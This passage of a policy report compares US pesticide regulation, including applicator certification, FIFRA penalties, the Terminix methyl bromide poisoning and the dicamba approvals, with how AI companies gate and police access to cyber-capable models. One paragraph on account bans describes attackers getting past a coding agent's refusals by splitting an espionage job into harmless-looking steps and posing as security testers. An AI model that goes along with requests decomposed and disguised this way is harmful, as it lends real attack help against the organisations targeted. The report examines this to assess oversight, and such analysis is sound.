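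South Korea is one of the clearest cases. *Effect of prohibiting the use of Paraquat on pesticide-associated mortality* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2017) examined all deaths from external causes between 2009 and 2013, comparing the two years before the government withdrew paraquat's approval in 2011 with the two years after it banned purchases in 2012. The analysis adjusted for factors such as age, season, province and occupation. According to the studies that Utyasheva and colleagues cite, deaths from pesticide suicide fell from 5.26 to 2.67 per 100,000 people. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same years, but the size and timing of the fall make the ban a likely cause.

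Japan's paraquat controls are closer to FIFRA's dealer checks. From 1986, buyers had to show identification and sign for paraquat, and the government also replaced a strong formulation with a weaker one. Deaths from pesticide poisoning fell from 2,648 in 1986 to 221 in 2019. The identity check does not account for all of the decline, because the weaker product and reduced use of other highly toxic insecticides also contributed.

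Utyasheva and colleagues work at a centre for preventing pesticide suicides and argue for ending paraquat use, so they take a side in this debate. They also note that restrictions may work better in countries with strong enforcement, so US certification might do better than the schemes that failed elsewhere. But a ban has the advantage of removing paraquat from farm sheds, whereas certification leaves it within reach of the applicator's family. A large randomised trial in Sri Lanka also found that encouraging households to store pesticides safely was unlikely to be effective.

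None of this directly measures whether certified people handle pesticides more carefully than uncertified people. It would be hard to compare the two groups fairly because certified applicators use more dangerous products and use them more often. A better test would be to compare states that require farmers to pass an exam with states that only train them, if researchers accounted for differences in crops and in how thoroughly states record accidents.

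### OpenAI's access tiers for security work

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. It verified individuals' identities automatically and gave a limited set of organisations models that refused fewer security requests. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). In August it reorganised the programme into the Daybreak Blue and Red tiers. The table compares the tiers' rules, taken from OpenAI's help page, with pesticide certification.

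| Step | Restricted pesticide | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults | Adults and organisations | Businesses, with a few individual exceptions |
| Who decides | A state agency, under a plan EPA has approved | OpenAI | OpenAI, in a separate and stricter review |
| Proof of identity | Photo identification at the exam or course | Identity verification. Individuals also need a physical security key to sign in. | Stronger verification |
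| Proof of competence | Exam or approved training | Questions about the applicant's security work, with no exam | The same |
| Declared purpose | The category of work on the certificate | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches | Also authorised attacks, such as testing a client's network |
| Further approval for the riskiest products | Extra certification for fumigants and some poisons | Not available | Separate approval for the model GPT-6 Cyber |

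OpenAI also requires legal attestations and monitors use. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell it or build it into a service for their own customers. After approval, an organisation's administrator must enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects.

These rules can prevent some of the leaks seen with paraquat. A Daybreak customer never holds the model, so they cannot pass on a copy the way a certified applicator can give a friend a bottle of weedkiller. They could still run a request for a friend or lend out their account. The security key makes lending harder because a password alone isn't enough to log in, and monitoring may let OpenAI notice a change in behaviour. None of these checks would apply to an open-weight model.

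OpenAI can monitor only the use it can see. In April it warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models for customers who do not let it keep their data, and for those who use its models through another company's platform. Even when OpenAI can see everything, it may struggle to tell whether an attack is authorised, because a request to break into a server can look the same whether or not the owner has agreed. A state inspector who finds an applicator spraying a field has an easier job, because the inspector can check the land, the product and the certificate.

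An analyst who uses an AI agent to test a network is in a similar position to an applicator whose worker is in a distant field. Part 171 requires the applicator to train the worker, give instructions for the site and stay reachable. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers some similar advice. It recommends defining which systems the agent may touch, isolating the work from sensitive systems, and using an automatic review that checks riskier actions before they run. But a customer that ignores these recommendations does not necessarily break OpenAI's rules.

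OpenAI has also changed its access conditions quickly. Its August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, and required security keys for individual accounts from 1 September 2026. According to its help page, Red is now closed to new individual applicants, and existing users have until 1 October to meet the security key requirement.

### How Anthropic selects customers

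Limiting Mythos 5.1 to a small group makes it easier for Anthropic to know who each customer is and to check on them afterwards, but a capable security firm outside the group may have no clear standard to meet. A state could not run pesticide certification this way, because its plan must set out what applicants need to know, and its law must list the grounds for refusing or withdrawing a certificate.

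### Proposals for qualified AI users

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, 2025) recommends "differential access" to AI tools that could be used in cyberattacks. Low-risk tools would be widely available, riskier ones would go to selected users, and the most dangerous would be closed by default. Defenders would get priority at each level.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose requiring cloud companies to verify customers who buy enough computing power to train advanced models. The scheme, which borrows from banking, covers people who build models, so it would not cover someone who misuses a finished one. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing their identity. That could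 stop one attacker from opening hundreds of accounts, but it would not show that the holder was competent or well-intentioned.

A pesticide certificate identifies the holder, is evidence of training and is backed by a public authority. These proposals treat those functions separately. A closer AI counterpart would be a licence for security testers, issued by a government or professional body, that any AI company could check before giving someone access to its most permissive models.

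### Who should decide which users are legitimate?

Under FIFRA, the state decides who is competent, the dealer checks the certificate, and neither has much reason to favour one qualified buyer over another. In the Daybreak programme, OpenAI writes the criteria, judges the applicants, sells the service and monitors its use. Critics of such arrangements say a private company should not decide who counts as a legitimate defender. The company could reject a competitor or a researcher who had embarrassed it, and the applicant would struggle to prove the motive.

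OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. Identity checks fit that promise well, because a person's documents are either genuine or not. But the help page also lists other factors, including the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor requires judgement and probably favours established firms over students and independent researchers. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval, and the help page describes no way to appeal a refusal.

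Private control has some advantages over a public scheme. OpenAI can see how customers use its models and can tighten or relax access within weeks, while the 2017 pesticide revision took years to reach the states. Competition may also limit the harm from an unfair refusal if another company offers a comparable model. It offers less protection for users of the strongest models, because few companies make them and those companies may impose similar restrictions.

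With a public licence, a government could set the standard for competence and hear appeals while each company continued to verify accounts and monitor use. Writing the exam would be the hard part. A pesticide exam can test whether someone understands wind limits and protective clothing, and applicators who understand these are usually less dangerous. A security exam would identify skilled testers, but skill also makes an attacker more dangerous, so the licence would have to rely more on the applicant's record and on checks after approval.

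## Who inspects, who is punished and how often

Certification and label rules have little effect unless someone checks how applicators use the product. State agencies do most of that checking, while EPA concentrates on the companies that make, import and sell pesticides.

### States police users and EPA polices makers

FIFRA gives a state "primary enforcement responsibility" for pesticide use, usually called primacy, as long as EPA judges the state's laws and enforcement adequate. According to EPA, most states and territories and several tribes have it. EPA must refer any report it receives of significant misuse in one of these states to the state. It may take the case itself if the state has not started suitable enforcement within 30 days, and it can withdraw primacy from a state that neglects enforcement.

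EPA also pays for part of the work, giving out about $24 million a year under agreements with 49 states, six territories and 23 tribes. Its ten regional offices negotiate and oversee these agreements. In return, a state must keep a searchable record of its inspections and cases, follow a fixed scale when choosing a sanction, and refer some cases to the regional office under agreed priorities.

State inspectors also do some of EPA's work on manufacturers. At least one employee in each state must hold an EPA inspector's credential, because state law does not always give inspectors enough authority. The National Association of State Departments of Agriculture (NASDA, 2026) cites inspections of pesticide factories and of products on sale as examples of work done under federal authority. The same official might therefore inspect farms under state law and pesticide plants under federal law.

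### The scale of penalties

The maximum federal penalty depends on who broke the law. The table takes the categories and criminal maximums from the U.S. Code's *§ 136l. Penalties* and the current civil fines from the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. Congress originally set the civil fines at $5,000, $1,000 and $500.

| Offender | Maximum civil fine per offence | Maximum criminal penalty for a knowing violation |
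|---|---|---|
| Registrant | $24,885 | $50,000 and one year in prison |
| Dealer, retailer or other distributor | $24,885 | $25,000 and one year in prison |
| Commercial applicator of restricted products | $24,885 | $25,000 and one year in prison |
| Pest-control service that uses only unrestricted products | $2,353 for the first offence, $3,650 for later ones | $1,000 and 30 days in prison |
| Private applicator or householder | None until after a written warning or an earlier citation, then $3,650 | $1,000 and 30 days in prison |

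If a farmer sprays an insecticide on a crop the label does not cover, the most EPA can do through civil enforcement for a first offence is send a written warning. A contractor who did the same with a restricted product could owe $24,885 for a first offence. Prosecutors could also charge the farmer for a first offence, but they would have to prove that the farmer acted knowingly, and the fine under FIFRA could not exceed $1,000.

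States can be harsher under their own laws. In 2017, for example, Arkansas raised its maximum fine for the worst dicamba violations to $25,000.

EPA can also be lenient with businesses. Before setting a fine, it must consider the firm's size, the effect on its ability to stay in business and the gravity of the violation. It may send a warning instead if the offender took due care or did no significant harm. Guidance from EPA (2018) applies the warning option to commercial offenders whose violation is minor, typically because the product has low toxicity, nobody was harmed, and the firm has a clean record and bears little blame.

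The longest prison term in FIFRA is three years, for using or revealing a product's confidential formula with intent to defraud. The other criminal offences carry a year or less, even if someone is poisoned, so prosecutors who want longer sentences have to charge something else. In April 2025 a court sentenced a woman to seven years for racketeering and conspiracy. She had taken part in a Hawaii crime ring that worked partly through a pest-control firm and had released a pesticide in two nightclubs. She had also given the state false fumigation logs that named her as the certified applicator on hundreds of jobs, which shows that inspectors can be misled if they check only paperwork.

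### What EPA's yearly figures count

EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) lists over $10.6 million in FIFRA penalties for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). EPA concluded 94 consent agreements, in which a company accepts a penalty without a contested hearing, and 54 "expedited" settlements, which carry small, non-negotiable fines for violations that are easy to correct. It also issued 36 orders to stop selling or using a product, refused 469 imports, and kept nearly 1.4 million pounds of illegal pesticides out of the country.

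The total penalties EPA assesses in pesticide cases vary considerably from year to year. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Continues Aggressive Enforcement of Pesticide Laws, and Penalties Are Increasing* (2025), EPA assessed $12.43 million in 2021, when many cases involved products sold during the Covid-19 pandemic, $6.7 million in 2022 and $7.09 million in 2023.

The same article breaks down 122 actions that EPA had taken by 30 July 2025. Forty were expedited settlements with companies that had not filed their annual production reports, with an average penalty of about $1,100. Another 42 were refusals of imports at the Montana and North Dakota border. The remaining 40 were consent agreements, often for selling unregistered or misbranded products, with an average penalty of about $213,000. Three large cases account for roughly 60% of the money in those agreements, so the average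 is a poor measure of the typical penalty.

The largest penalty, $3 million, covered more than 2,000 sales of unregistered pesticides and over 1,400 breaches of a stop-sale order. That is less than $900 per violation, against a maximum of $24,885. The penalty appears to be from the case in which Costco agreed to pay $3.1 million over antimicrobial work gloves and air filters.

Federal enforcement hardly involves the people who spray pesticides. It mostly concerns paperwork, imports and unregistered products, as one would expect if states handle misuse. A record year for EPA penalties is therefore not evidence that farmers or exterminators are following labels more closely.

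EPA's enforcement record for the year is disputed, though the dispute covers all environmental laws, not just pesticide law. EPA reported nearly 8,300 inspections, the second-highest number in eight years, and the most concluded civil cases in nine years. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA touts enforcement*, reports that former officials credit the Biden administration. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which tracks federal environmental data, found that 71% of cases begun and settled in the first year of President Trump's second term carried no penalty, and that inspections had fallen.

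Both accounts can be accurate. EPA's fiscal year includes almost four months under President Biden, and its tally of concluded cases includes many that began earlier. EDGI counted only cases that started after the change of administration. EDGI's measure is better for judging current policy, though cases that settle within a year are probably simpler and cheaper than average.

### The odds of an inspection

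OMB's *FIFRA STAG Compliance Monitoring Program*, a federal budget office page on the state grants, gives the most useful national figure, a forecast of about 78,000 inspections by states, territories and tribes in fiscal year 2017. That total covered farms, factories, retailers and ports as well as applicators.

If all 78,000 annual visits had gone to the country's roughly one million certified applicators, each would have been visited about once in 13 years on average. The real interval must be longer because inspectors also visit others. If a quarter of the visits went to certified applicators, which is only an assumption, it would be about 50 years. With more than 100 million households in the country, an ordinary householder will almost certainly never meet a pesticide inspector.

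These are averages, and inspectors do not choose people at random. Someone whose neighbours complain, or who sprays in a town where people can see the work, is much more likely to be inspected than someone on an isolated farm.

The federal fine is a weak deterrent for farmers. A farmer who grows 1,000 acres and has already had a warning faces a maximum fine of $3,650, or $3.65 an acre. With a one-in-13 chance of an inspection that is certain to find the violation, the expected cost is about 28 cents an acre per year, much less than the farmer could lose to weeds. Most farmers who follow the label presumably have other reasons, such as protecting their crops and health, staying on good terms with neighbours and avoiding lawsuits. For a contractor, losing the certificate could cost far more than any fine, because the business depends on it.

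### Investigating a drift complaint

A drift case usually begins with a neighbour's complaint. Suppose a tomato grower finds curled leaves and calls the state's agriculture department. An inspector photographs the damage, notes where it is worst and sends leaves to a laboratory. The inspector also finds out who sprayed nearby, asks for their spraying records and compares the dates with weather data.

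Damage that is heaviest along one edge of a field and fades across it suggests that droplets blew in from that side. Uniform damage across a wide area is more typical of vapour, which may have come from several fields over several days.

Delay makes pesticide misuse harder to prove. Dicamba symptoms on soybeans generally take one to three weeks to appear, and the plants and weather break the chemical down in the meantime. Some states also limit how long people have to complain. Illinois allows 30 days from the incident or from when the grower first noticed the damage. Some plants react to such small amounts that a laboratory may find no residue in visibly injured leaves, so a negative test does not clear the applicator.

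A positive test shows which chemical reached the plants but not who sprayed it. If three neighbours used the same weedkiller that week, the residue may match all of them. The test also doesn't show that anyone violated the label, since dicamba can move even after a careful application. The inspector needs to establish the wind conditions at the time and place of spraying, and the suspect may be the only person who measured them.

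The 2026 dicamba label requires applicators to record 24 items, which inspectors can use as evidence. An inspector can compare the wind reading recorded at each refill with data from the nearest weather station, and can treat a missing record as a violation in itself. But the applicator writes the record, the station may be miles away, and farmers have to record much less about most other weedkillers. Many complaints therefore end without a finding against anyone, even where the damage is real.

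### The holiday villa on St John

Evidence faded in the same way in one of the most serious misuse cases of recent years, even though four people were in hospital.

On 18 March 2015, two employees of the local Terminix company, part of a large US pest-control business, fumigated a villa at the Sirenusa resort on St John, in the US Virgin Islands. They used methyl bromide, a highly toxic gas, to kill wood-eating powder post beetles. The villa was the lower unit of a two-unit building, and a family of four from Delaware was staying upstairs. The Justice Department's *TERMINIX Companies Agree to Pay $10 Million for Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide* describes the method as "tape and seal", in which workers closed off the affected area with plastic sheeting and tape, then released the gas. Local officials later faulted the company for not sealing the whole structure, the news site VI Consortium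 reported.

Using methyl bromide in the villa was illegal however well the workers sealed it, because EPA had banned indoor use of methyl bromide products in 1984 and the label did not authorise treating a home. The pesticide was classed as restricted-use because of its acute toxicity. The branch manager, Jose Rivera, held an applicator's certificate from the Virgin Islands government and had trained at the local university. He knew he had to read and follow the label, according to the Justice Department's *Terminix Branch Manager Sentenced for Illegally Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide* (2019). EPA told McCarthy (2015) that the gas came from licensed distributors in Puerto Rico (*Methyl Bromide Used In St. John Resort Came From Puerto Rico*).

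On 20 March the family went to hospital with weakness, violent muscle jerks and confusion, and three of them needed ventilators. *Severe Illness from Methyl Bromide Exposure at a Condominium Resort*, by Kulkarni, Duncan and colleagues, reports that doctors first suspected fish poisoning or another type of pesticide. But other people who had eaten the same food were well, so investigators asked the resort's management about chemicals and learned of the fumigation. By the end of June all four had left acute care, but three were still in inpatient rehabilitation with serious nerve damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Terminix offers $87 million settlement to Delaware family sickened by pesticide* (2016) reports that the father was paralysed and that the civil settlement was tentative.

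Kulkarni and colleagues identified 37 other people who might have breathed the gas there, either that month or during an earlier fumigation in October 2014. They interviewed 16, of whom six had symptoms such as headaches. Four of the six were emergency responders.

Nobody sampled the air during the fumigation, so there is no way to know how much the family breathed. When EPA measured the air in the upper villa six days later, on 24 March, it still contained 1.12 parts per million of the fumigant, more than three times the level at which EPA becomes concerned about a 24-hour exposure outside work. Blood tests were of limited help because doctors took three of the four samples after dialysis had begun. Prosecutors did not need an exact dose because the label prohibited any use in a home. Investigators of pesticide drift rarely have such a simple rule to apply.

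On 25 March, the Virgin Islands government ordered the company to stop using methyl bromide. Investigators then found that the March job was one of many. Prosecutors charged the companies over the two fumigations at the resort and the treatment of 13 homes on St Croix and St Thomas between September 2012 and February 2015.

In 2017 the local company and its parent, Terminix International, were each fined $4.6 million after pleading guilty. The local company also had to pay $1.2 million for EPA's response and clean-up. The fines far exceed the $25,000 that FIFRA allows for a commercial applicator, probably because general federal sentencing law permits larger fines tied to the harm done. Rivera pleaded guilty to four of 14 counts. In January 2019 he received 12 months on each, the most FIFRA allows for one count. He was to serve the terms at the same time, followed by a year of supervised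 release, according to the St. Thomas Source's *Exterminator Gets 12 Months for Misused Pesticides* (2019).

Every check before use had worked as designed. The product was restricted, the sellers were licensed, the manager was certified and the label was clear. The illegal fumigations still went on for two and a half years, and were discovered because a whole family fell ill at once and investigators thought to ask about chemicals. The people interviewed who had been exposed only in October 2014 reported no ill effects, so that fumigation might never have been discovered without the March poisoning. The United States has no national system for tracking methyl bromide poisoning, and Kulkarni and colleagues note that other cases may have gone unrecognised.

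### Audits and the argument over grants

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Better Manage State Pesticide Cooperative Agreements* (2018) concluded that EPA could not be sure its enforcement grants to states were reducing the risks of pesticide misuse. EPA staff did not consistently check whether a state's request was reasonable, and funding per planned inspection varied widely between states. Some variation is sensible, since a visit to a remote ranch costs more than one to a suburban garden centre. But the auditors found that EPA's guidance did not clearly define what counted as reasonable, so staff had little basis for telling a costly inspection from a wasteful one.

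EPA has since issued new guidance for the agreements, covering 2022 to 2025. It was already cautious about measuring results. In the notes to its dashboard of state figures, it calls state and tribal performance "a complex and difficult matter to analyze and explain". For instance, some tribes run programmes under their own authority, and EPA never counts those inspections. The caution is fair, because a state could raise its numbers with quick visits to shops, while one that spent weeks on a difficult pesticide drift case would appear to have done little. But if inspection counts are a poor guide, EPA needs another way to judge what states do with the money.

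Recent White House budgets have gone further and proposed ending the grants. The 2026 budget proposed eliminating the $24.2 million for pesticide enforcement and $13 million for other state pesticide work (Environmental Council of the States, or ECOS, 2025). For 2027 the White House again proposed cutting over $1 billion from EPA's grants to states, arguing that states should be able to pay for their own programmes after decades of practice.

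NASDA responded by requesting $24.5 million for enforcement in 2027. It argues that the grants keep inspections uniform across the country and that EPA's endangered species rules have substantially increased what states must check. The dicamba labels support the second claim, since an inspector may now have to verify runoff points and species bulletins as well as wind speed. The White House is right that some states could afford the work. Others would probably do less, and registration assumes that users follow the label, so weaker enforcement in those states would undermine approvals that EPA gives for the whole country.

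### Account bans as enforcement

A company that hosts an AI model can monitor its users far more closely than any inspector can monitor pesticide users. It can run automatic checks on every request, keep the logs and close an account within minutes.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a detailed example. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used the agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

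The attackers got past the model's refusals by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps and claiming to work for a security firm testing defences. Like Rivera, they passed as qualified people doing legitimate work. Anthropic caught them through its monitoring much sooner than anyone caught Terminix, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Banning a user's account is a weaker sanction than a fine or prison, because the user can try again with a new name and payment card or move to a rival's model. Attackers working for a foreign government have little to fear from US courts, so a ban may be the only penalty they ever face. But a ban could hurt an ordinary business that relies on the model as much as losing a certificate does an exterminator. FIFRA entitles people to notice and a hearing in their home county before they have to pay a civil fine, while an AI provider can close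 an account first and consider an appeal afterwards. Closing the account first makes sense during a cyberattack but is hard to justify when the evidence is ambiguous and the harm is not urgent.

The provider also earns money from the people it polices. Every ban loses it a customer, and the temptation to overlook misuse is greatest with large accounts. EPA has a milder conflict of interest because it relies partly on industry fees, but it loses nothing when it fines a farmer. A provider still has reasons to act, including its reputation, possible lawsuits and the risk that regulators will step in. Anthropic published a report on an episode that embarrassed it. In the same report, it argued that defenders need capable models like Claude, so publication also served its commercial interests.

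Outsiders can do little to check such accounts. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical details other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Published cases also do not show how many offenders a provider missed or decided to keep as users. Pesticide enforcement has plenty of gaps, but auditors can examine a state's case files and criticise EPA for failing to use them. A similar check on AI would require providers to preserve their logs of serious misuse, record what they did about it and open those records to a public inspector, much as states must track their pesticide cases and refer some of them to EPA. It would not cover open-weight models, because no provider logs their use.

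## How an approval is changed or withdrawn: dicamba from 2016 to 2026

Inspections and fines deal with people who break label rules. When a product does damage even when people follow the rules, or because the rules are too hard to follow, EPA has to change the approval itself. The fullest recent example is dicamba sprayed over growing cotton and soybeans. EPA first approved this use in 2016 and has rewritten the terms several times since. Federal courts have struck down its approvals twice.

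### What EPA can do after approval

Section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires registrants to report to EPA new facts they learn about a product's unreasonable adverse effects. EPA uses these reports, along with reports from states and the public, to decide whether to change the directions, restrict some uses or require more protective equipment.

Companies do not always pass on all the incident reports they receive. In September 2021 EPA wrote to the dicamba makers to remind them of their duty to do so. *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba*, an EPA memorandum (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021), describes how one company then produced reports missing from its official count, which suggested that it had left out 20% or more of incidents. One possible reason was that the company required growers to call a hotline even if they had already told one of its employees about the damage.

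EPA must also re-examine each registration every 15 years, in a process called registration review. It can order new studies if it needs them, as the National Law Review's *SCOTUS* explains. The weedkiller glyphosate is under review now. In August 2026 EPA published the results of its search for health studies and invited comments until 24 September, according to EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts* (2026).

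Earlier attempts to re-examine old pesticides ran decades late. According to Hornstein's *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Congress originally wanted the work finished by 1976. In 1988 it set a new target of 1997, and by 1993 government auditors thought EPA might need until 2002 or later.

The quickest way to change a label is for EPA and the company to agree on new wording. Hornstein wanted EPA to keep this option but use it more openly, because critics had accused the agency of making secret deals. He proposed that EPA announce each negotiation when it began, keep a public record of the meetings and allow 30 days for comment on the result.

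If the company refuses, EPA can move to cancel the registration. The company may then demand a formal hearing, which resembles a trial, and can normally keep selling the product in the meantime. Hornstein found that these hearings took more than 1,000 days on average. EPA had set up a separate process, Special Review, to deal with the worst products faster, but some reviews took more than a decade. The prospect of such delays gives EPA a strong reason to settle for weaker label changes than it wants.

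EPA can suspend a product during a cancellation case if it poses an "imminent hazard". The company can usually insist on an expedited hearing first. In an emergency EPA can stop sales at once, as it did in August 2024 with the weedkiller DCPA, which can harm unborn babies. That was its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. EPA can also suspend a product if the maker fails to supply data EPA has demanded. Hornstein thought this a weak threat, because EPA had to lift the suspension once the data arrived and could not punish the company further for being late.

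When a registration ends, warehouses, shops and farms still hold some of the product. EPA issues an "existing stocks" order on whether people may sell or use it, and for how long. A short deadline limits the damage but can leave farmers without a weedkiller in mid-season and with leftover product to dispose of.

### Seed on sale before the spray

Farmers have used dicamba since the 1960s on crops such as corn, which resists it naturally. They could not spray it over cotton and soybeans until there were varieties engineered to tolerate it. The Department of Agriculture decides whether companies may sell engineered seed freely, and EPA decides which herbicides farmers may spray on the crop.

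The department cleared the tolerant seed in 2015. Farmers grew tolerant cotton commercially that year and tolerant soybeans in 2016, but they had no dicamba product they could legally spray over either crop until EPA approved one in the autumn of 2016. Older dicamba products, which evaporate more readily, were already on the market for other crops. Using them over cotton or soybeans broke federal law, but reports of damage to neighbouring fields began in 2015. In 2016 an Arkansas farmhand killed a farmer in a dispute over drift.

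Tindall and colleagues note that EPA heard of damage from 2015 onwards, yet its incident database contains no dicamba cases for 2014 to 2016. The database therefore understates the damage before approval. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, later suggested that the two agencies coordinate their decisions on tolerant seed and the matching herbicide.

### More rules and more reports

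In 2016 EPA approved dicamba products that their makers had reformulated to evaporate less, and it limited the approvals to two years. After widespread complaints in the first season, EPA and the makers agreed in October 2017 to change the labels. The new labels made the products restricted-use pesticides, required applicators to take training specific to dicamba, and lowered the maximum wind speed for spraying. A year later EPA extended the approvals for two more years, barred uncertified workers from spraying even under supervision, and allowed spraying during fewer hours of the day.

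The table gives the number of incidents in EPA's records for each season, from Tindall and colleagues, beside the main changes then in force. They had no total for 2020.

| Season | Reported incidents | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 1,400 | First approved products |
| 2018 | About 3,000 | Restricted use, dicamba training, lower wind limit |
| 2019 | About 3,300 | Certified applicators only, shorter spraying day |
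| 2021 | 3,461 | Cut-off dates, larger buffers, compulsory additive against evaporation |

Reports of damage more than doubled in the first season after EPA restricted the products. Training could still have helped, because farmers also sprayed far more dicamba once it was legal, and the counts are not adjusted for acreage. The 2021 total may include some incidents twice, since companies and states sometimes report the same one. But EPA had expected the new rules to reduce damage, and none of these figures shows a decrease.

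### The 2020 ruling and what farmers could still spray

Farm and environmental groups challenged the first approval in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2018, after the judges had read the briefs and heard oral argument, EPA replaced that approval with an amended one. According to the National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026), which opened the latest of these lawsuits, the court dismissed the case in 2019 because the approval under challenge no longer existed, and it told its clerk to speed up the next case.

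In June 2020 the same judges ruled for the groups and struck down the 2018 registrations of three dicamba products. They found that EPA had "substantially understated the risks it acknowledged" and had ignored others. According to the Center for Food Safety's *EPA Reapproves Dangerous, Drift-Prone Pesticide Dicamba*, the court faulted EPA for failing to consider how dicamba would "tear the social fabric of farming communities".

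EPA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later found that political considerations had influenced the 2018 decision. EPA (2021) acknowledged in a press release that senior managers had changed career scientists' analyses and conclusions without documenting why. This finding is more damaging than an ordinary scientific mistake because registration depends on EPA's scientists weighing the makers' data honestly.

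The ruling came in the middle of the growing season. Within days EPA issued an existing-stocks order that stopped nearly all sales. Farmers and contractors who already had the products on the day of the ruling could keep spraying until 31 July if they followed the old label. The order protected farmers who had planted tolerant seed relying on EPA's approval, but it left their neighbours exposed for most of another season to a use that the court had just found EPA should not have approved.

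### A million acres in 2021

Four months after the ruling, EPA registered two dicamba products again and extended the registration of a third, Tavium, which the court had left in place. The new approvals were for five years. Farmers could no longer spray soybeans after 30 June or cotton after 30 July, and they had to leave larger buffers and add an agent to the spray to slow evaporation. EPA expected these measures to answer the court's objections.

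The first test came in the 2021 season, when EPA received reports of damage to more than 80 kinds of plant from 29 of the 34 states where this use was legal. The damage affected more than a million acres of ordinary soybeans. That is a little over 1% of all US soybean land, but roughly 4% of the land where the crop was vulnerable, because about two-thirds of soybean land was planted with tolerant seed. The total excludes a 160,000-acre wildlife refuge in Arkansas.

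Damage varied widely by state. Arkansas had 509 incidents covering about 758,000 acres, more than two-thirds of the national total. Minnesota had more incidents, 711, but they covered only about 37,000 acres. Georgia grew more than a million acres of cotton and reported one incident. Some state officials saw damage across whole landscapes, while officials in states with few reports wanted to keep the spray and perhaps let farmers use it later in the year.

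About 290 incidents occurred in counties where the label imposed extra restrictions to protect endangered species. EPA knew of no case in which dicamba had harmed a protected species, but it accepted that these incidents made such harm possible.

The real number of incidents was probably much higher. EPA had earlier compared its records with a 2018 Department of Agriculture survey of soybean farmers and estimated that it received reports of one incident in 25. If the same ratio held in 2021, there were more than 86,000 incidents that year. That is a rough guess, since nobody had repeated the survey and the ratio may differ for vineyards, gardens and parks.

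A separate survey of nearly 300 fruit and vegetable growers in the Midwest helps explain why some damage goes unreported. Only about 6% reported herbicide damage to the authorities every time they found it. About half worried about relations with their neighbours, 40% saw no benefit in reporting, and 32% thought the offender would face no meaningful consequences. The survey covered all herbicides, though growers named dicamba most often. Insurance may also discourage complaints, because insurers may treat drift as pollution and refuse to cover it. A farmer in a dry year might therefore worry that a drift complaint would undermine a claim for drought losses.

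Tindall and colleagues could rarely tell why a particular field was damaged. Some farmers sprayed after the cut-off date. On a small share of tolerant fields, farmers may have used dicamba products not approved for spraying over the crop. EPA had predicted in 2020 that many applicators would get the buffers wrong, because the correct distance depended on the county, the wind and the plants nearby. But officials from many states believed evaporation caused most of the damage, and some people told EPA that dicamba moved off the field even when applicators followed every instruction.

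EPA concluded that the number, severity and geographic spread of dicamba incidents had changed little from before the 2020 rules. In a later draft assessment, it found no evidence that the rules had reduced incidents, as DTN's *Nearly 3,500 Dicamba Reports* (2022) noted.

### Why EPA did not cancel the approval

EPA did not withdraw the products after concluding that its safeguards had not worked. In December 2021 it announced that the required legal steps would probably take too long to affect the 2022 season, unless the makers themselves asked for changes. The Center for Food Safety's *EPA Admits Continued Widespread Dicamba Drift Damage* quotes the center's science director, Bill Freese, who thought the evidence already justified a ban and called further study "procrastination".

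EPA also had practical objections to a sudden ban. Farmers choose seed months before planting, and alternatives might have run short. Many farmers would have switched to crops that tolerate 2,4-D, a similar weedkiller to which weeds can also become resistant. Banning dicamba on soybeans but not on cotton could have increased crop damage in states that grow both, because farmers would have planted more soybeans vulnerable to dicamba beside cotton sprayed with it.

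The benefits that EPA had weighed against these risks were also shrinking. In some trials in Tennessee, the full labelled dose controlled only 40% to 60% of Palmer amaranth, one of the main weeds that farmers wanted dicamba for. EPA feared that resistance would spread as it had with glyphosate, for which reports of resistant weeds rose from 14 by 2003 to 172 by 2020. The makers had told EPA of one confirmed case of dicamba resistance, while university scientists were finding more. Tindall and colleagues wrote that EPA questioned whether the companies were doing enough to manage resistance, as their registrations required.

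States could tighten the rules themselves, but EPA had made that harder. Some had used their power to register products for special local needs to add restrictions quickly. In 2020 EPA decided that the law did not allow this, so states had to write ordinary regulations instead. Illinois expected that to take up to 120 days, and Nebraska told EPA that it did not have the capacity. Meanwhile EPA rejected attempts by Georgia, North Carolina and Tennessee to loosen the federal label, because they had not shown that their changes would cause no unreasonable harm.

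State investigators were struggling too. Arkansas had 30, and in 2021 they were still closing cases from 2017 to 2019. Officials in badly affected states told EPA that farmers seemed to have given up on them.

### Struck down again and approved again

On 6 February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down the 2020 approvals, mainly because EPA had not given the public notice and a chance to comment first. The omission had also slowed the lawsuit. Under FIFRA a challenge goes straight to an appeals court if EPA has held a public hearing, and a comment period counts as one. Otherwise it has to start in a district court. For the same reason, an appeals court in Washington could not hear a case that soybean and cotton growers had brought over the same approvals, according to RFD-TV's *Federal Court*.

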